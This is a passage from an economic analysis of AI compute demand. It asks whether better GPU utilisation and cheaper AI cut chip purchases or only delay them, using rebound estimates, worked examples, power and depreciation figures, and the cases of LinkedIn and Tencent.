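Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took the opposite view and wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft was spending heavily on data centres, so he had good reason to hope that cheaper AI would bring in more customers.

The investors who expected chip purchases to collapse were wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that the four largest American cloud companies planned to invest about $325 billion in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 exceeded $500 billion. Most of that money was for data centres and the accelerators in them.

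But this doesn't prove that Nadella was right about the cause. Purchases might have grown even faster if DeepSeek had never released R1. Models such as R1 and o1 also write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which takes more computing power per question however efficient the software is.

Zhang and colleagues tried to use the episode as a natural experiment by checking whether DeepSeek's release, at about a tenth of its rivals' prices, had changed what other models cost. Rivals' list prices hardly moved in the following eight weeks. Repeating the calculation for other eight-week periods gave much the same price effect, so the release provided no special evidence about how customers respond to price. Many customers also cared more about quality than cost. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet still accounted for more than 80% of customer spending on OpenRouter.

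### Why growing use doesn't prove rebound

The same problem affects the most common argument for the Jevons paradox, which is that spending on AI has soared while AI has become much cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

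Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown 4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). It reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the cost of the same work falls 13-fold a year and spending rises 4-fold, Anthropic gets 52 times as much work done as the year before. That would imply an elasticity of about 1.5 if only the price had changed.

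Models also became good enough to write software and carry out long tasks, and millions of people started using them. The same method, which attributes all of the growth in use to lower prices, gives an absurd elasticity of about 19 for OpenRouter. Use there grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, while the average price customers paid fell by 17% a year, or about 39% over the whole period.

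Chip purchases can rise even when an efficiency gain has saved a large number of chips. Suppose u doubles, the price halves and use triples, so customers need 50% more chips than before. If the elasticity is 0.5, the lower price alone raises use by only 41%. Better models and new customers raise it a further 2.12-fold, and would have done so even if u had not changed. Without the efficiency gain, customers would have needed 112% more chips than before, so the gain saved 29% of the chips they would otherwise have needed.

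The choice of price also matters, because customers rarely want last year's performance, even at a thirteenth of the cost. Zhang and colleagues found that on OpenRouter the price of a model of constant quality fell by 71% a year, while the average price paid fell by only 17%. Customers took most of the gain as better models. A better model may need more computing power for each token, so the falling cost of an old benchmark score is a poor guide to how many chips today's work requires.

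Rising incomes can have a similar effect. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) simulates electricity demand under different assumptions. Changing the price elasticity moved demand by no more than 5% either way, while assuming that AI use grows much faster than incomes raised mid-century demand by about 150%. These results follow from the assumptions, so they aren't evidence that price matters little, but they show that AI use could grow enormously with hardly any rebound.

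*Expert Assessment* (2025) presents Meta as a clear case of rebound because its AI kept using more electricity despite large efficiency gains. Meta's engineers did find new uses for AI, but showing that the efficiency gains caused the growth in electricity use would require identifying projects that Meta would have turned down at the old cost.

### Virtualisation and the cloud

Companies have improved their use of idle hardware before. In the early 2000s, they often gave each application its own server so that a fault in one application couldn't disrupt the others. Most of these servers did little work. Virtualisation software then let several applications share a server as if each had a machine to itself. Cloud companies took this further by pooling demand from many customers.

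A hypothetical company has 1,000 servers that are busy 10% of the time. Virtualisation raises this to 40%, so the company needs only 250 servers. If its work then quadruples over several years, it needs 1,000 again. Comparing the number of servers at the beginning and the end would show no saving, but without virtualisation the company would have needed 4,000.

Similarly, data centres across the United States used nearly the same amount of electricity through most of the 2010s while doing far more computing, and server sales didn't collapse. *Sustainable Computing* (2022) emphasises that efficiency gains have not reduced computing's total energy use, because demand grew faster. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that the older gains lowered costs and emissions because demand for computing was then finite. They can both be right, because total use didn't fall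 much compared with earlier years but was far lower than it would have been without the gains.

The flat electricity use doesn't show that the elasticity was 1. Video streaming and smartphones created a lot of new work in those years, and much of it would have come even if servers hadn't become more efficient. The company in the example would have the same number of servers whether cheaper computing caused all of the fourfold growth in its work (a 100% rebound) or none of it (no rebound). Electricity use is also only a rough guide to server sales, because newer servers do more work with each kilowatt-hour.

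Electricity use later rose again, partly because AI added a new kind of work that needs a lot of power and partly because the easiest savings were running out. A company that has raised its servers' busy time from 10% to 40% can't quadruple it again, so if its work keeps growing, it has to buy more servers or faster ones. Unlike well-run AI labs, companies that keep their GPUs busy 5% of the time may still have years of savings ahead, as the owners of half-empty servers did in the 2000s.

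### The case for rebound

Short-run estimates could miss uses of AI that nobody has paid for yet. Suppose a law firm would pay $2 to have an AI agent check a contract, and the check costs $10. The firm buys none, even if the price falls to $3. At $1.50, it may have every contract checked. A researcher who studied only the fall from $10 to $3 would conclude that price doesn't affect demand. Firms also need time to redesign their work around a cheaper tool, so demand could grow much more over five years than over five weeks.

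Reasoning models make a large rebound more likely, because developers can always give them more time to think or have them try a problem several times. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* describes the demand for computing power as "virtually unbounded" for this reason. In training, a lab with a fixed budget buys the same number of chips after an efficiency gain and trains a larger model, so the elasticity is exactly 1. If the larger model earns more and the lab raises its budget, the elasticity is above 1.

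The best reply is that customers can have a use for more computing power without being willing to pay for it. If doubling the thinking time raises the share of correct answers from 90% to 91%, many customers will take the cheaper answer. For the number of chips to rise, customers have to spend more in total after the price falls, and take that money from another part of their budget. This could easily happen if AI replaces expensive human work, but it is less likely for a chatbot that already answers well enough.

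Past use is also a poor guide because many customers didn't pay by the token. Belt and Thomas explain that companies often paid a flat subscription, and providers slowed or limited their use when computing power ran short. Those customers wanted more than their subscriptions allowed, so they would have used up any efficiency gain that raised their limits. In April 2026, Anthropic began moving business customers to a fee of $20 per seat plus a charge for each token. Customers who pay for every token are likely to drop their least valuable uses, which leaves less unmet demand to absorb the next efficiency gain.

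### The case for saving

*Carbon Connect* (2024) cites earlier research that found rebounds of 10% to 40% as technologies became more efficient. If AI were similar, doubling u would cut the number of chips needed by 30% to 45%. But the rebound for AI could be well above 40%, because people's time limits the use of AI less than it limits the use of most older technologies. A driver whose car becomes twice as efficient won't drive four times as far, because driving takes up the driver's time, but a company can start a thousand more AI agents without hiring anyone to supervise them.

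Better utilisation is more likely to reduce demand for chips when the gain comes from chips that customers have already paid for. Suppose a company rents 64 GPUs and keeps them busy 5% of the time. It could run far more work on them for no extra rent, so if it doesn't, it probably has no more work worth doing. When better scheduling lets it fit the same work on 16 GPUs, the cost of an extra job barely changes, so the company has no reason to use more AI and can return the other 48 GPUs.

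The effect of giving up those 48 GPUs depends on the rest of the market. During a shortage, another customer will take them almost at once, and total use will rise without anyone buying fewer new chips. If chips are plentiful, the returned GPUs compete with new ones and push rents down. A small fall in rents attracts some new work, but at an elasticity of 0.5 that work replaces only part of the lost demand, so cloud companies need fewer new chips. The company could also keep all 64 for fear of another shortage, in which case better scheduling would not affect anyone else.

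## Do the gains reduce purchases of new chips or only delay them?

Even if cheaper AI attracted no extra use, a growing company that got more work from its chips would eventually run out of them. Suppose its needs grow by a factor of r each year, and better software multiplies the work each chip does by g. The company then reaches any given number of chips later than it otherwise would. The delay is the time its needs take to grow by a factor of g:

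delay = ln g ÷ ln r years

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the delay in months.

| Growth in needs per year | 1.5 times the work per chip | 2 times | 3.6 times (MFU from 11% to 40%) | 4.5 times (MFU from 11% to 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (a hypothetical slow-growing company) | 18.5 | 31.7 | 59.0 | 69.3 |
| 2.5-fold (world sales of new computing power) | 5.3 | 9.1 | 16.9 | 19.8 |
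| 3-fold (world stock in 2025) | 4.4 | 7.6 | 14.1 | 16.5 |
| 4.5-fold (OpenAI in 2025) | 3.2 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 12.1 |

The last two columns apply only to a lab as inefficient as xAI reportedly was. A well-run lab that can still gain 15% would delay its purchases by about six weeks if its needs triple each year.

The faster growth rates come from Epoch AI, which reports that the computing power chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the electrical capacity OpenAI disclosed to estimate that the company went from 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's spending, implies growth of only 3.2-fold, in which case doubling the work per chip would cover seven months of growth instead of five and a half.

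These figures show how fast companies added chips, which may differ from how fast their needs grew. If needs grew faster than companies could buy chips, the true delays are shorter.

### Fewer chips, or the same chips later

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, all in use, and its need for compute triples each year. Without any gain, it needs 300,000 chips after one year and 900,000 after two. If each chip does twice as much work, the company needs 150,000 and 450,000, so it buys 50,000 chips in the first year instead of 200,000, and 300,000 in the second instead of 600,000.

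Permanently needing half as many chips is equivalent to needing the same number 7.6 months later. The effect is large even if we call it a delay, since the company has avoided buying 150,000 chips after one year and 450,000 after two.

If the company's needs level off after two years, it stops at 450,000 chips and never buys the other 450,000, so the gains reduce its purchases rather than only delaying them.

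If factory output limits the supply of chips, purchases may not fall. Suppose the world has a million chips and needs 2.5 million by the end of the year, but factories can make only another million. If better utilisation gets 1.2 times as much work from each chip, the number needed falls to 2.08 million, so customers still buy everything the factories make. Sales start to fall only if the gain exceeds 1.25 times. With a gain of 2 times, customers need only 1.25 million chips in total and buy 250,000 new ones. Purchases also stay the same if a lab has a fixed budget for chips.

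Growth in the largest AI labs' computing power will probably slow within a few years. Epoch AI considers a case in which the two largest labs start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs each year, while the world's total triples. Within five years, they would be using about 80% of the total. After that, their computing power could grow little faster than chip production. To keep quadrupling it, they would need the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

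The effect of a slowdown depends on its cause. If a lab's needs double each year instead of quadrupling, a twofold gain delays purchases by a year instead of six months. But if needs are still quadrupling and factories can't keep up, unmet demand builds up, and the lab has even less reason to cancel an order.

### Gains that have to be repeated

Most gains in utilisation happen once, but engineers often have to start over when a new chip or model arrives. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports that software raised performance per watt on the model DeepSeek V4 by up to five times in a month.

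Suppose new chips do only half the work they could until engineers have tuned the software, which takes six months. If the stock triples each year, 42% of the chips are less than six months old, so the whole fleet does 79% of the work it could. Cutting the tuning time to three months raises this to 88%, or about 12% more work. The engineers have to tune every new generation this quickly to keep the gain, but doing so doesn't increase it. At the world's 2025 growth rate, the gain would delay purchases of new chips by about five weeks.

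Some efficiency gains build on each other, which slows the growth in the number of chips needed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Each H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work. If that improvement happened every year and the amount of work grew 4.6-fold a year, providers would need about 18 times as many H100-equivalents after three years, instead of 97 times. Part of the improvement probably came from new chips with faster memory and links, which peak arithmetic speed doesn't measure, rather than from better software.

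### Electricity for idle chips

An idle chip still uses electricity, as do the processors and fans around it. Suppose a busy H100 and its share of the data centre use 1.4 kilowatts, and an idle one uses 0.6. If 1,000 of them are busy half the time, they use 1,000 kilowatts on average. If better scheduling keeps them busy 90% of the time, they use 1,320. The site does 80% more work for 32% more electricity, so each unit of work takes 27% less electricity.

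Many sites can supply the extra electricity without a larger grid connection. Nvidia explains that operators traditionally reserve enough power for every rack to run at its maximum at the same time, which seldom happens.

Nvidia sells software called MaxLPS that lets racks share this unused power, so that the operator can install more of them. In Nvidia's inference test, the software cut the power reserved for each GB200 rack from 125 kilowatts to 90 without reducing output, which makes room for 39% more racks. But the power is spare because the chips aren't working at full strength. Nvidia notes that a site which mainly trains models may have room for fewer racks at first, because training draws more power. An operator that puts its idle chips to work therefore can't also give all their unused power to new chips.

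Saving power in this way can increase chip purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that a 100-megawatt site could hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs if it used all of Nvidia's power-saving methods. Nvidia says MaxLPS allows up to 40% more GPUs. If the 40,000 includes that full gain, the site would otherwise hold about 28,600, so an operator limited by power would buy about 11,400 more GPUs.

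### Fill the old chips or replace them?

A site that can't get more power has to choose between using its old chips more fully and replacing them. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network. A GB200 needs 2,090 watts but has 2.5 times the H100's peak speed, so it does 1.76 times as much arithmetic per watt.

If the old chips are busy less than 57% of the time, keeping them busy all the time raises output more than replacing them with new chips that are idle just as often, and it requires no new hardware. Above 57%, replacing them raises output more. In practice, owners can't fill every hour, so the threshold is somewhat lower.

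The case for replacement is stronger for inference with large models. Nvidia says its GB300 racks do up to 25 times as much work per watt as its H100 generation on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 10 times as much on Kimi K2.6. These are best cases, and Nvidia wants to sell new racks, though SemiAnalysis made the measurements. At a tenfold gain, keeping the old chips fully busy would be better than replacing them only if they had been busy less than 10% of the time.

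The operator may also have too little power to switch on all its chips, as Amazon reportedly did at some sites. It should then run the chips that do the most work per watt and leave the others off. Better scheduling can't get more work out of the chips that are off, but they could still be useful at a site with spare power.

### Does only 60% of the power go to AI work?

The 60% that Cawley reported in October comes from a single example that Nvidia calls "representative". Of the 100 megawatts entering the site, cooling and other building systems take 20, losses in the racks take 10, and failures, restarts and saving checkpoints take 10. Nvidia uses the example to present MaxLPS and gives no measurements from real data centres to support it.

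The first deduction is plausible for current chips. Nvidia says elsewhere that a site with Blackwell systems draws 1.25 times the power of its computing equipment, which means the building uses 20% of the total. For Rubin, Nvidia gives a ratio of 1.1, which lowers the building's share to 9%. If nothing else changed, a Rubin site would have about 71 megawatts for AI work instead of 60.

Epoch AI estimates that when a site is at its busiest, GPUs take 41% of its power, whole servers take 63%, and all computing equipment takes 71%. So the share that goes to "AI work" depends on whether that includes the processors, memory and network that the GPUs need.

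The 10-megawatt deduction for failures is harder to accept as typical. It is about 14% of the 70 megawatts that remain after the first two deductions, while Meta's engineers lose only 3% to 5% of GPU time to failures on runs with 32,000 GPUs, although Beam's run lost considerably more. A site that only does inference has no training run to restart.

### How long old chips stay in service

An owner with spare power should keep an old chip running as long as its rent covers its running costs. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 and its share of the server use about 22 cents of electricity an hour, excluding cooling. The chip rented for $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, so few owners had a reason to switch one off.

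If a site is short of power, its owner has to compare what an old chip earns with what a new one would earn in its place. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* puts the price of a server with eight new B300s at about $500,000, which is $1.43 per GPU-hour over five years without interest. At the late-November rent of $10.85, a B300 would earn $9.42 an hour after this cost, or about $4.25 an hour for each kilowatt it uses. An H100 earns about $2.03. Replacing the H100 is therefore more profitable unless the B300's rent averages less than about $5.90 over the five years. Rents could easily fall that far as newer chips arrive, so replacement is risky.

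Estimates differ on how long the chips remain valuable. In early 2025, Amazon cut the period over which it spreads the cost of some servers from six years to five, while Meta extended its own to 5.5 years. The investor Michael Burry puts the useful economic life at two to three years. Philpot, marketing director at Luxor Technology, argues for five to seven years or more. Microsoft's Azure cloud retired some GPUs seven to nine years after their launch, and when contracts for H100s ended, CoreWeave rented the chips out again at 95% of the original price. The Azure figures overstate the life of an individual chip if Microsoft bought it long after launch, but the evidence still suggests that Burry's estimate is too low.

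Failure rates don't support such a short life either. Meta had 148 GPU failures among the 16,384 H100s in its 54-day Llama 3 run, or about 6% a year. Philpot gives 9%. Even at 9% a year with no repairs, 62% of the chips would still work after five years.

Keeping old chips longer adds little to the world's supply of computing power while sales are growing fast. If the total computing power ever sold triples each year, using chips for six years instead of four adds only 1% to the stock in use, because almost all of it is new. If that growth slows to 30% a year, the same change adds 22%.

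A longer life also makes new chips a better investment. A GPU that costs $62,500 with its share of the server has to earn $1.78 an hour to pay for itself in four years, but only $1.19 over six. Companies that expect six years of rental income will order chips they would otherwise consider too expensive. High rents therefore keep old chips running and encourage companies to buy new ones.

### Which buyers would buy less?

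| Buyer | What usually limits its purchases | Likely effect of a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | How much useful AI work it has | Rents fewer chips when its contract ends |
| Neocloud | Tenants and loans | Buys less if tenants return chips and rents fall |
| Hyperscaler | Electricity and chip supply | Uses the freed chips itself or rents them out |
| Leading lab | Money and available data centres | Trains larger models or serves more customers |

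Ordinary companies have the best reason to buy less, although most of those that reported idle GPUs in VentureBeat's survey still planned to add or change platforms. Many companies rent their chips, so if they cut back, cloud companies would lose sales first, rather than Nvidia.

Five hyperscalers held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They can move chips freed by better utilisation to other teams or to cloud customers, so a gain in one department needn't reduce the company's orders for new chips.

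Leading labs were still looking for more capacity in late 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that the two labs were seeking sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects were running late. A site that size could power roughly 10,000 to 14,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. A lab seeking such small sites is unlikely to respond to an efficiency gain by buying fewer chips.

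### Purchases that companies postponed

There is no well-documented public case of a large buyer cancelling a chip order because it was using its existing chips better. The clearest case of a postponement is LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In August 2026, its executives told WIRED that the company would keep its GPU investment steady and its computing and storage capacity flat until June 2027. LinkedIn said it had doubled the efficiency of its GPUs in six months.

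LinkedIn measured how much computing each team used and assigned jobs so that machines sat idle less often. Raghu Hiremagalur, its chief technology officer for infrastructure, said GPU use in training was above 95%. LinkedIn also trained smaller models to do the work of larger ones and moved some tasks from GPUs to ordinary processors. Holmes reports that it replaced some OpenAI models as well (*LinkedIn Swapped Out Some OpenAI Models to Keep Its Server Costs Flat*). Better utilisation therefore accounts for only part of the saving.

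The plan appears to delay expansion for about as long as the formula predicts. LinkedIn's stored data was doubling each year, and if its computing needs grow at the same rate, a twofold gain covers exactly one year of growth. The company is still buying servers to replace old ones, and Erran Berger, its chief technology officer for engineering, expects it to expand its data centres again eventually. WIRED warns that the plan may not last the year.

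LinkedIn's decision hardly affected Microsoft's total spending. TechRadar's *LinkedIn says it won't be spending big on AI hardware this year* reports that Microsoft invested $41 billion in one quarter, mostly to serve cloud customers, and describes LinkedIn's computing as negligible by comparison.

Tencent is a more doubtful case. On the earnings call for the last quarter of 2024, its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said that DeepSeek's methods let the company train models "without needing to add additional GPUs at the pace previously expected". Data Center Dynamics' *Tencent slows GPU deployment blames DeepSeek breakthrough* (2025) reports that Tencent still planned to invest a low-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025. Thirteen percent of its 2024 revenue would be about $11.8 billion, more than the $10.6 billion it invested in 2024.

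Tencent's president, Martin Lau, later made a similar argument about inference, saying that doubling its efficiency would in effect double the company's GPU capacity. Tom's Hardware's *China’s Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs* contrasts this with a rise of nearly 300% in Tencent's GPU spending.

Tencent's investment in the third quarter of 2025 was 24% lower than a year earlier, though managers expected the full year to exceed 2024 (KrASIA, *Tencent tempers AI spending as profits rise for a twelfth straight quarter*). By then, however, the company was struggling to buy GPUs. It said it had enough for its own work (Dataconomy, *Tencent slows spending due to lack of GPUs*, 2025), which fits Mitchell's earlier account, but Lau said the cloud business would have grown faster if chips had been easier to get (Sun, *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*). If better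 software had freed some GPUs, Tencent would probably have rented them to cloud customers and still wanted more.
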